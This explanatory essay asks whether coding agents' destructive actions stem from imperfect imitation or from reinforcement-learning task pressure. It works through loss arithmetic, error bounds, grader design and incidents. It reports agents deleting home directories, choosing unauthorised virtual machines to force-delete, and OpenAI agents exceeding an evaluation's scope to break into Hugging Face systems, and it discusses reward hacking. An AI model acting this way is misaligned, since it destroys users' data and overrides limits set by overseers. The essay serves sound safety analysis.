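# Do Destructive Actions by AI Agents Come from Imitation Error or from Reinforcement-Learning Task Pressure?

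## What are the two explanations, and how are coding agents trained?

A coding agent is a language model with access to a computer. It reads files, writes code and runs commands until a task is finished, often with nobody watching each step. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6, the model behind its coding agent Codex, had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, wrote that in the most common case the agent tried to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the location of a user's personal folder, at a temporary directory, and then deleted the real `$HOME`. He called this "an honest mistake" in the post, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

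Developers first train coding agents to imitate human text and then to finish tasks. Either kind of training could produce an agent that runs a deletion no sensible developer would run.

A destructive action is an act by an agent that deletes or overwrites data or systems, that is hard or impossible to undo, and that nobody authorised. Authorisation matters because the same command can be routine or disastrous, depending on what the user wanted deleted. For example, developers routinely use the command `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists it among the dangerous operations that even a simple request such as "clean the folder" can involve, along with several commands that discard work in Git, the standard tool for keeping versions of code.

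Destructive actions are also a narrower category than overstepping. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model tends to go beyond the user's intent more than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. An agent can overstep without being destructive, for example by adding an unwanted feature that the user can easily remove.

### From human text to finished tasks

Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text and code, most of it written by people. OpenAI says the data for GPT-5.6 includes material from the public internet, from partner organisations, and from users and its own trainers, who supply or generate it. The model receives the beginning of a document and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next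 in the document, and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

This is a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to give high probability to what a human did or wrote in the same context. The demonstrator is the person or group whose behaviour the model learns to reproduce. In pretraining, the demonstrator is roughly everyone who has put code online.

The loss does not depend on the consequences of an error. Suppose a cleanup command should end at a certain point, but the model assigns a little probability to one more folder name. The penalty is the same whether that folder is empty or holds ten years of photographs, because the formula uses only the probability of the correct token. The loss also doesn't measure whether a document's author was competent, so the model is trained to predict terrible scripts in the same way as excellent ones.

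This stage produces the base model, which continues documents but does not reliably work through a task. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect transcripts in which an agent receives a task, runs commands, reads the output and makes progress, and they train the model on these with the same kind of loss. The demonstrations often come from another model instead of a human. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes fine-tuning as using expert demonstrations to transfer abilities from stronger models. The paper's own pipeline turns issues from the code-hosting site GitHub into executable tasks and has several agent frameworks attempt them. A simple statistical classifier then removes weak transcripts, and a language model grades the rest in pieces, since a whole transcript is often too long for it to read at once.

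Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the transcripts that survive a filter, so the choice of filter is very important. The obvious choice is to keep the runs whose final tests passed. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this misleading when used alone, because some passing runs hard-code the answer, bypass a mechanism or take shortcuts aimed at the tests, while some failed runs contain good searching and repair. This filter would also keep a run that wiped a folder and then passed the tests, unless someone checked for that separately.

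In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task itself instead of copying an example. A program or another model scores the attempt, and this score is called the reward. Training makes the model's actions more likely when a high reward follows them. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), the tasks come from real GitHub issues. The agent reads and edits files and runs commands, and the reward comes from unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should.

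*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, shows how little such a reward can contain. The agent has a single tool, which runs any command inside an isolated container. When the agent stops, the environment copies the tests into the container, runs them on its final state, and returns 1.0 if every test passes and 0.0 otherwise.

Three hypothetical runs at the same task show how that rule works. In the first, the agent fixes the bug and scores 1. In the second, it fixes the bug but also deletes a folder that no test reads, and still scores 1. In the third, it finds that it would have to delete the folder to continue, so it stops to ask, leaving the bug unfixed, and scores 0. The reward doesn't favour deletion itself, but deleting this folder cannot affect the score, while stopping to ask loses all of it.

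Other developers measure more. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 tasks, of which 1,000 involved existing code repositories. For those 1,000, they used two kinds of hidden tests: tests that fail before the work and should pass after it, and tests of existing behaviour that already pass and should keep passing. The second kind is a partial check on side effects. An agent will lose its reward if it deletes a module those tests rely on, but probably not if it deletes the developer's untracked notes.

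Developers can reward any behavior they can score, including restraint. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), OpenAI used RL to train GPT-5-Codex to run tests repeatedly until they pass, but also to follow instructions precisely and write code that closely mirrors human style. After noticing that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destructive actions when they ran into a user's edits, OpenAI added a simulated user to the training of GPT-5.3-Codex. The simulated user made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for leaving those edits alone.

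The RL explanation is therefore about task pressure, not RL in general. Task pressure is the tendency, learned from rewards for finished tasks, to finish a task even when doing so causes harm that the reward does not account for.

Imitation can also come after RL. The KwaiKAT team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialist models that each go through fine-tuning and then RL, before the team merges them into one by on-policy distillation. In that method, the final model makes its own attempts, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists. The final model therefore learns to imitate models that RL has already changed.

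### Aiming and missing, or not stopping

On the imitation-error explanation, training has put most of the probability on what a developer would do, but the agent sometimes does something else. An imitation error is a difference between what the model does and what the demonstrator would have done in the same context. A clear example dates from December 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted most of the contents of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) reproduced the command, `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items look like project leftovers that a developer would remove when tidying up. The last, `~/`, is the user's entire home directory. No developer would want it in the list, and it is hard to think of a task score that including it would raise.

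On the task-pressure explanation, the agent continues where a developer would have stopped, because reward during training made that behavior likely. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* recounts an internal case in which a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The agent could not find them, chose three others without asking, and force-deleted workspaces. The commands worked on the machines the agent had picked, so this was not a typing error. A human colleague would presumably have replied that the three named machines were missing. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's own documentation covers this pattern of looking for alternatives and acting destructively instead of asking the user.

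The virtual-machine case also fits the literal definition of an imitation error, since the developer would not have deleted those machines. The two explanations differ in how the model came to behave differently from the developer. If the cause is imitation error, training made the model more like the developer but not enough, and a more accurate imitator would have left the files alone. If it is task pressure, later training made the model less like the developer, which a reward that counted the damage would have prevented.

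Both explanations can apply to the same action. Imitation might leave a small probability on a drastic command, and RL might then raise that probability because the command tends to get tasks finished. Or one model might learn in RL to keep going regardless, and a second model, fine-tuned on its transcripts, might copy the habit without ever receiving a reward. The second model would have acquired its task pressure by imitation, so knowing which training stage came last would not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

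Calling the `$HOME` deletions an "honest mistake" is consistent with both explanations. By Sottiaux's account, the agent deleted the wrong directory by accident. But it had first chosen to redirect a setting that much other software depends on, and then to run a deletion without checking which directory it would delete. It may have learned to work that way from human scripts, or from many training runs in throwaway containers where carelessness had no consequences.

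### Careless humans, missing knowledge and open permissions

Some deletions may be accurate imitation of human mistakes. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was supposed to delete temporary Python folders but wiped the drive because of one misplaced backslash. The article calls it a typo that could have happened to anyone. If developers writing the same script misplace the backslash exactly as often as the model does, the model has made no imitation error, because it has learned to make the mistake at the same rate they do. If instead developers make the mistake in one of every 10,000 such scripts and the model makes it in one of every 500 (invented figures), most of the model's mistakes don't come from copying developers. A single incident can't show which case is true, because that requires comparing the two rates.

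Destructive actions may also come from a lack of skill or information. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case in which a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but only point to a location elsewhere on the disk. The cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files. The agent had the right plan but misunderstood how the disk was laid out. A Windows specialist looking at the same listing might well have noticed the problem, but plenty of other developers would not. Where a developer with the same information would have done the same thing, neither imitation error nor task pressure is needed to explain the action.

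Ordinary bugs also belong in this category. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that correctly flagged the home directory as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. People write bugs like that, and so would a system trained in an entirely different way. Lack of skill counts as imitation error only where the demonstrator had the skill and the model failed to learn it.

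Permissions get much of the blame in public discussion. By default, OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that limits file edits to the current project and blocks network access. Users can approve full access instead. Most of the deletions Sottiaux described happened with full access on, no sandbox, and no automatic review of risky commands.

That explains the size of the loss but not why the agent chose to delete files. Inside the sandbox, the agent would have issued the same command to delete the home directory, but the command would have failed with an error message. Sottiaux seems to accept this distinction. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that he called the behaviour undesirable even when a user has deliberately turned the protections off. Because blocked commands rarely make the news, public incidents come disproportionately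 from machines where nothing blocked the command, so they are a poor guide to how often agents attempt such actions.

### The human-level ceiling argument

The answer matters because of the human-level ceiling argument, which is that a good imitator of humans will not do what no human would or could do, and so is about as safe as a human. The argument combines a claim about ability with a claim about conduct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) states that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to surpass the people it imitates. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) states that an imitation learner should mostly act only as its human mentor would.

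If destructive actions come from task pressure, this argument still holds for imitators, but it no longer covers the agents people use, because RL has moved those agents away from their demonstrators. If they come from imitation error, the problem is what counts as "good", because an imitator can match developers on nearly every command and still differ on the one that empties a disk. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) starts from this difficulty. Whoever runs an imitator wants events to unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator in charge throughout, but one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events. The paper proposes an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each available action and uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator for more data.

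## How could imperfect imitation of human developers lead to a destructive action?

The pretraining loss averages over all tokens and does not weight errors by the harm they cause, so a rare error barely raises it. A model can therefore imitate developers very well by this measure and still be much more dangerous than they are in a few situations.

### Rare deletions barely affect the loss

Take a set of risky contexts, such as a cleanup script that has got as far as `rm -rf` and needs a folder name. Suppose human developers name a folder they shouldn't in 0.01% of these contexts, and the model does so in 1% of them. (These figures are invented, as are the others in this example.) The model's extra loss in such a context is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If q is the human rate and p is the model's rate, the formula is:

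q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With q = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, this comes to about 0.0095 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one token in a million falls in such a context, the average loss rises by only about 0.00000001 nats, even though the model names the wrong folder there 100 times as often as people do.

By comparison, if the model makes the harmless mistake of being slightly wrong about where developers put line breaks, and this adds 0.01 nats to the loss on one token in a hundred, the average loss goes up by 0.0001. That is about 10,000 times as much as the deletions add, so training can reduce the loss far more by fixing the line breaks.

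The rise in average loss stays tiny even if the errors are concentrated in a few contexts. Suppose the model matches developers in 99 risky contexts out of 100, but in the last one it gives the wrong folder a probability of 99%. Its overall deletion rate is again about 1%, and the average loss rises by about 0.00000005. Concentrated errors are harder to fix after training. Lowering a model's temperature makes it pick its most probable option more often, so it will almost never pick a wrong folder that has a 1% probability. If the wrong folder already has a 99% probability, a lower temperature makes the model pick it slightly more often.

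The loss also penalizes a model more for missing something people sometimes do than for doing something they almost never do. If people deleted in 1% of risky contexts and the model in only 0.01%, the extra loss would be about 0.036 nats, nearly four times as much as in the original example.

This error is not inevitable. A training set of ten trillion tokens would contain ten million of these risky contexts, which is plenty of data for learning a rate of 0.01%, and a large enough model might well learn it. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller. It takes about 300 independent examples without a deletion to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 for 0.01%. A model can also learn caution from other text, such as manuals that warn about `rm -rf`. The arithmetic shows that such an error could persist through training, but we would need to measure real models to know how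 often they make it.

### One wrong step can lead to others

Coding agents take many steps per task, so small error rates add up. If an agent departs from what a developer would do in 0.1% of its steps, and a task takes 500 steps, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The average is half a departure per task if one departure doesn't make the next more likely.

Imperfect imitation could lead to a destructive action when one mistake causes another. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that learns from recordings of human drivers. A driver who is braking is nearly always still braking a moment later, so the car learns to predict braking from earlier braking. If it then brakes by mistake, it keeps braking. Similarly, a coding agent could lose track of which folder it is in. Its next command, `rm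 -rf build`, might be what a developer would type in the folder where the work started, but it could delete needed files in the agent's current folder.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how bad this can get:

J(imitator) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. T is the number of steps, and ε is the imitator's error rate in situations the demonstrator encounters. T is squared because an error can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps after it. The demonstrations give the imitator no practice in the situations that follow its own mistakes, so its low error rate may not hold there.

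For the 500-step task, the upper limit T²ε is 250, half the maximum possible cost. If the first error made every later step wrong, the expected number of wrong steps would be about 107, more than 200 times the 0.5 expected if mistakes were independent. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

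The same paper explains when the growth is milder. If the imitator's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches by itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Most coding mistakes have a small u, because a developer who inherits a bad edit can restore the old version from Git in seconds. But if an agent deletes the only copy of some files, nobody who takes over can recover them, so u is large and the bound is less reassuring for destructive actions than for other mistakes.

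Ross and colleagues also propose a remedy called DAgger, which runs the imitator, records the situations the imitator gets into, has the expert supply the right action for each one, and retrains on all the data so far. For coding agents, this would mean paying developers to work through many half-broken projects. On-policy distillation, which the KwaiKAT team used to merge its specialist models, is similar but uses models as the teachers.

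### Does the length of the task really matter?

The quadratic bound is now somewhat less of a concern for language models. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that imitation with the log loss, the loss used in pretraining, can keep error from growing with the length of a run. The token losses in a transcript add up to the negative logarithm of the whole transcript's probability, so training on tokens also trains the model on entire runs, and errors don't have to multiply from step to step.

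Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the result as a formula. With n demonstrations and a finite set Π of candidate models, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

D² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

D is the Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution of runs and the demonstrator's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and its square is the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible runs, where p and q are a run's probabilities under the two distributions. The formula does not include the number of steps. If each whole run is scored between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score is at most D below the demonstrator's.

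If a run scores 1 when it destroys nothing and 0 otherwise, the imitator's rate of destruction can exceed the developers' by at most D, whether the run takes 50 steps or 5,000. Longer tasks therefore may not make the problem worse, but the guarantee is weak when destruction is rare. A distance of 0.09 allows an imitator to destroy something in 1% of runs when developers do so in 0.01%, a hundredfold increase.

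The result also requires that the model be able to represent the demonstrator's behaviour. The score has to cover the run as a whole, so that a longer run can't build up a larger penalty just by being longer. The set of candidate models also can't grow with the number of steps, and a language model helps meet this condition by using the same parameters at every step.

Coding agents probably do not meet the first condition. Rohatgi and colleagues give a small model learning from a more powerful one as an example of where it may fail, and developers often build coding agents this way. Rohatgi and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, errors can grow with length again, because next-token training can choose a model whose squared distance from the demonstrator grows in proportion to the number of steps, even if another available model is very close to the demonstrator. They prove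 that no loss that adds up token by token can avoid this in general. Other methods avoid it in principle but are impractical to compute.

Imitation errors can grow faster in robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies actions that can take any value in a range, such as how hard to turn a wheel. For simple imitators, whose actions vary smoothly with the situation, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances normally die out. The paper finds ways to avoid this, such as having the robot commit to several actions at once or collecting more varied demonstrations. The exponential result does not apply to coding agents, because they choose from a fixed list of tokens, and the paper contrasts its result with that case, where errors grow polynomially at most.

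Something like the braking loop also exists in language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models both the knowledge and the plan for long tasks, so the models only had to carry out the steps. They made more mistakes when their context already contained mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, although letting a model reason before it answered reduced it. An agent may likewise continue unsafe behaviour that is already in its transcript. However, the mistakes in this experiment were slips in simple tasks, so they are only weak evidence about actions as destructive as wiping a disk.

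### Records leave out what the developer knew

A terminal log might show a developer deleting a folder called `data_old`, but it won't show that she had made the folder ten minutes earlier or had asked a colleague about it over lunch.

Suppose the training data contains many such folders (the numbers are again invented). In 90% of cases, the developer knew that the folder was a spare copy and deleted it. In the other 10%, she knew that it was the only copy and kept it. The developers never asked which it was, because they already knew. If nothing in the text distinguishes the two cases, the best possible imitator will delete the folder with 90% probability every time, and it will never ask first, because the developers never did. It will therefore destroy the only copy in 9% of all cases, although the developers never destroyed one.

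More data would not help, because this model already predicts the records as well as anyone could. It still makes an imitation error in the relevant sense, because a sensible developer in the agent's place, knowing only what the agent knew, would ask before deleting anything. The records contain very few developers in that position.

The Alignment Forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that imitating someone who knows more than you is equivalent to guessing the missing facts and then acting as confidently as if you had observed them. The post stresses that nothing in the model's behaviour reveals that it was guessing. The same problem can arise when the imitator has all the information but is worse at reasoning about it. For example, a developer may see at a glance which files a pattern like `*_tmp*` will match, and so skip the trial run. A model imitating that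 developer will skip the trial run just as often, even though it needs the trial run more because it is worse at reading patterns.

The post also suggests that RL could help here, since a model that is regularly overconfident will lose reward. That works only if the reward is lower when the model's actions cause damage.

The errors become less intuitive once the model has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

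When the model has to choose for itself, it picks each box with probability one half, which is reasonable. If it picks the first box, it then predicts a prize with certainty, because everyone in the training data who opened that box found one. The correct probability is still one half. The model has treated its own choice as evidence that somebody knew where the prize was.

The equivalent for a coding agent would be to write `rm -rf data_old` and then continue as though someone had checked the folder, because in human transcripts someone usually had. Ortega and colleagues show that an agent should learn only from the effects of its actions, never from having chosen them. They also note that the problem shrinks when observations reveal the hidden fact. This seriously limits how far the argument applies to coding agents, which can list a folder's contents, look at dates and read the project's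 history. The argument is strongest for facts that aren't on the machine, such as whether a colleague still needs the data.

### What careful people reveal

Records that do include the checks can help a learner recognise danger, because people are most careful where mistakes would be worst. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) tested whether a learner could do this without ever seeing an accident.

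The test used a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move had a chance of going in a random direction. A player could give up some reward for a level of care, c, and the move then went as intended with probability 1 − 2^−c, which is 50% at level 1 and about 97% at level 5. The learner used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards and penalties that would explain someone's behaviour.

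Without the care levels, a standard method given 10,000 runs by a computer player still greatly underestimated the penalty for falling off the cliff, treating it as bad but not catastrophic. With the care levels, 100 runs by an ideal computer player were enough to show how severe the penalty was. When one of the two researchers played the game ten times, the estimates were noisy but again showed a severe penalty.

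One person playing a toy game is weak evidence, and the player held down a key to indicate how careful they were being. Developers don't label their care that way, but they do list a folder before emptying it, make a backup, or run a command in a mode that only prints what it would delete. A complete terminal log would include those steps, while a finished script on GitHub often contains only the deletion. A model that learns mainly from finished scripts would miss much of the evidence about which commands experienced developers are wary of.

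### An imitator that can't keep up

Even with a complete record, the model may be unable to do what the developer did. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this with a block-stacking robot in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A human stacks the blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

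By many natural measures, the best way for this robot to imitate the human is to fail every time. The human never stacks the blocks slowly, so a slow success never matches what the human does, while a failure matches 5% of the time. Log loss also favors failure, because the model can lower its loss by moving any probability it puts on slow successes to failures.

A coding agent can copy the text of a developer's commands more easily than the reasoning behind them. Suppose a developer cleans up a server by working out which files are still in use and deleting the rest. A model that can't tell which files are in use can still type the delete command, and its session will look a lot like the developer's. It would be better for the model to go slowly, moving the files somewhere safe or asking about each one. Developers rarely do this because they don't need to, so a model that imitates them is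 unlikely to do it either. Some proposals for safe imitation therefore make the model ask for help when it is uncertain, deliberately departing from what the human would do.

Christiano concludes that an agent trained to imitate people may still do things its user wouldn't do. It can't imitate them perfectly, so its behavior depends on how it approximates them. He still considers imitation more sensible than it first appears. An agent that copies people has little reason to devise elaborate schemes, but it can empty the wrong folder without one.

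### People wipe databases too

A perfect imitator of human developers would still occasionally destroy data, because human developers do. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes in unusual detail how this happens to competent people.

GitLab.com, a code-hosting service, kept a live copy of its main database on a second server. On the evening of January 31, 2017, a surge of activity made the copy fall so far behind that the engineers had to rebuild it. This meant emptying the data folder on the second server and then running a program to copy everything over again. The program hung without producing useful output. The engineers changed a setting, but then the database would not restart. They changed another setting and got the database running again, but the copying program still hung.

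At around 23:30, one engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left files in the way and decided to empty the folder again, but ran the deletion on the main server by mistake. The two machines had nearly the same name, `db1` and `db2`. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

The copying program had been working normally. It waits silently until the main server starts sending data. A colleague of the engineers knew this but wasn't there, and the instructions didn't mention it.

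GitLab then found that its backups were missing. The nightly backup job had been failing because it used the wrong version of the database software, and the mail system had rejected the emails that reported the failures. GitLab restored its data from a snapshot that an engineer had taken about six hours earlier for unrelated testing. The company lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts, and the site was down for about 18 hours.

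A model that imitated these engineers perfectly would, in the same position, sometimes wipe the wrong server. Neither imitation error nor RL would have caused that destructive action. The deletion command was correct but was run on the wrong machine. The incident also resembles an agent getting stuck on a step, where the obvious fixes fail and it tries a more drastic one. Finding this pattern in an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the agent learned it from rewards.

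An agent that made mistakes at the same rate as people could still cause more damage, because it can run far more sessions than one tired engineer. Some agents also couldn't limit the damage by stopping a command after two seconds, as this engineer did, because they see a command's output only after it has finished.

### Errors that serve the task

Imitation error does not readily explain a run of mistakes that all help with the task. The stray `~/` in Claude Code's cleanup command looks like a pure slip. If slips like that were the main cause, many deletions should have nothing to do with the task, and some should ruin it, for example by removing the code the agent was working on. An agent whose deletions nearly always clear an obstacle is doing something more specific than slipping. When OpenAI's agent couldn't find the three virtual machines it had permission to remove, it removed three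 others, matching the authorized number.

Imitation alone should produce some destructive actions that look like attempts to finish the task. Developers are trying to finish their tasks, so a model imitating them will mostly choose commands that seem to move the task forward, and its wrong commands will often look like failed attempts at progress. The GitLab engineer, for example, wiped the folder because leftover files seemed to be in the way. Fine-tuning on runs that passed their tests could strengthen this tendency, because the filter keeps the drastic shortcuts that worked and discards many that didn't.

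But an imitator should be only as persistent as the demonstrators in its training data. Log loss does not reward finishing a task, so it doesn't explain why an agent would delete obstacles far more often than its demonstrators did while leaving irrelevant files alone.

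## How could rewarding task completion lead to a destructive action?

Unlike log loss, RL rewards finishing a task, so it could explain why an agent would clear obstacles more drastically than its demonstrators did. Developers usually train agents with policy gradient methods, which make a model's actions more or less likely depending on the scores that follow them.

### How a score changes the model

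The model attempts the same task several times. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ, and a grader scores each one. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe how most current agent training uses these scores. It subtracts the group's average score from the score of each run, and the difference is that run's advantage, A. The update then moves the model's parameters in the direction that increases this sum:

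A₁ log p(run 1) + A₂ log p(run 2) + ...

Here p(run) is the probability the model gave to everything it wrote in that run. Runs that scored above the average become more likely and runs below it become less likely. The slightly changed model then makes new attempts, and the process repeats.

Suppose six of eight attempts pass the tests, and two of those six also empty a cache folder. The average score is 0.75, so each passing run has an advantage of 0.25 and each failing run has an advantage of −0.75. The update raises the probability of every step in the two runs that emptied the folder, including the deletion, because each run gets a single score that doesn't separate the steps that helped from those that didn't.

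That doesn't mean RL strengthens everything that ever happens in a successful run, because the update also strengthens the passing runs that left the folder alone. Averaged over many groups, the push on a choice between two actions is:

p(1 − p)(s₁ − s₂)

In this formula, p is the probability of the first action, and s₁ and s₂ are the average scores of runs that take the first and second action. If emptying the folder does not affect the score, the pushes cancel out on average. In the example, both runs that emptied the folder passed, but only four of the other six did, so emptying the folder becomes more likely.

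Li and Shi point out that when every run in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. Once a model passes a task every time, further training on that task won't remove a careless step it picked up earlier.

### Damage the tests never check

Li and Shi tested a reward that also penalizes damage a test-based reward would miss. They trained a small, four-billion-parameter model on command-line tasks. One version received a reward only for completing the task. Another also lost reward whenever it ran a command that a fixed set of rules flagged as harmful, such as `rm -rf` or a command that drops a database.

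The model trained without the penalty committed 3.71 violations per attempt, compared with 0.66 for the model trained with it. The penalised model also took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the other, so passivity alone does not explain its lower violation rate. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, which makes the experiment weak evidence about capable agents. Because it compares two trained models, the experiment shows that a reward for finishing fails to discourage harmful commands, but not that the reward encourages them.

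### Asking scores the same as failing

A reward for finishing can favour a risky deletion at a blocked step, where the agent cannot continue as instructed and must ask, stop or find another way. Suppose an old build folder is blocking the task. The agent can delete it and continue, or ask the user. The numbers below are invented.

If the agent clears the folder, it passes the tests 90% of the time. In 2% of cases, it destroys something valuable that the tests don't check. A passed task is worth 1 to the user, and the destroyed item is worth L. Asking is worth 0.6 to the user because the task will probably still get done, but later and with some inconvenience. The grader gives 0 for asking because the run ends with the tests still failing.

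| | Clear and continue | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the user | 0.9 − 0.02L | 0.6 |
| Score from the grader | 0.9 | 0 |

The user should prefer that the agent ask when 0.02L is greater than 0.3, or when L is greater than 15. If a finished task saves the user an hour, the agent should ask whenever the thing at risk would take more than 15 hours to replace. The grader's score does not include L, so clearing the folder scores 0.9 more than asking, regardless of whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's customer records.

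One fix is to subtract a penalty whenever the agent destroys something valuable. Since the damage happens only 2% of the time and asking still scores 0, the penalty would have to exceed 45 before asking became the better choice. If the grader detected only half of the damage, the penalty would have to exceed 90. It is much easier to penalise the agent for clearing a folder without looking inside it. That penalty applies every time, so it only needs to exceed 0.9.

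Current graders have a similar gap. In the conference slides *When AI Agents Meet Production Infrastructure*, Bell (2026) imagines an agent that has to remove a sensitive file from a project's history. If the agent says it isn't confident and does nothing, the benchmark gives it the same failing mark as if it had destroyed the whole repository.

Agents seem to be bad at asking for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed important information from coding and database tasks and gave four leading models a tool for asking a simulated human about it. The models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had all the information, but between 5% and 39% when they had to work out for themselves what to ask.

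These results fit the idea that the models were trained in settings where asking for missing information was never rewarded. However, asking would have raised their scores here, because the tasks were designed to be practically impossible to pass without that information. Some failures occurred because the model didn't detect that anything was missing, which can happen without any task pressure.

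The reluctance to stop can also be reduced. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a human, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that carried on until they ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%.

### Computers that nobody keeps

An agent rarely loses anything that matters during training. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding-agent system that runs every attempt in a fresh, isolated sandbox and scores it by checking the final state. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses for training and evaluation. A single unit of about 160 machines goes through around three million sandboxes a day, and the system stops each one after use or reclaims it when its time runs out.

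Files deleted in a sandbox stay deleted for the rest of the run, so an agent that removes code it needs will fail the tests and lose its reward. Huang and colleagues report that agents sometimes crashed or clogged the system unintentionally, through ordinary commands and mistakes. An agent can therefore learn to avoid damage that would make it fail its own task.

An agent can't easily learn from these runs that the other files on a machine may matter to someone. A training sandbox typically holds a project, the software it depends on and some tests, but not ten years of photographs or a colleague's half-finished analysis. Habits such as clearing everything and starting again, or deleting first and checking later, are reasonable there and are often the quickest way to get a clean build.

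*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to RL in practice, makes it a rule never to train agents against live systems, because exploration means trying actions that nobody anticipated. It permits irreversible actions only in production, with a human confirming the risky ones. These rules are sensible, but an agent trained under them will first encounter irreversible actions on somebody's real computer.

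Developers could put files that a real user would value in a sandbox, such as a folder of notes, and penalize the agent for losing them. The problem is therefore what developers include in the sandbox and score, not that they discard it afterwards.

### Obstacles that are meant to hold

Most obstacles in a coding task are there to be overcome, such as a missing package, a failed build, or an old process that is still using a file. The agent that keeps trying things gets the reward. But a permission error on a company server may be there because an administrator wanted to keep the agent out. The message can look exactly like one from a badly configured sandbox, where working around it was the right thing to do.

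Broken training tasks make this worse. If a task can't be solved in the intended way, every successful run contains a workaround. The policy gradient then makes workarounds more likely in the kind of situation where a deployed agent should ask the user what to do.

OpenAI has described a similar process. In July 2026, its agents went beyond the limits of an internal security evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found cases where a model was rewarded for actions outside the task's intended scope. It said that this can reinforce such behaviour. The behaviour became more frequent over part of one training run, and was especially common when the tools the agent expected were missing or not working. OpenAI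 says it tries to repair faulty tasks but can't ensure, at the scale of its training, that every task can be solved as intended.

OpenAI also says that persistence is crucial for complex work but "can amplify misalignment". Its models rarely gave up during the evaluation, and they turned to out-of-bounds methods more often as they went on. This could become more likely as tasks get harder and models reason more. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and OpenAI calls these a significant factor in what happened.

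OpenAI says all current leading models have a problem with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. It says it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has seen. It also says that hacks are hard to distinguish from acceptable shortcuts, because people often want an agent to find a shortcut.

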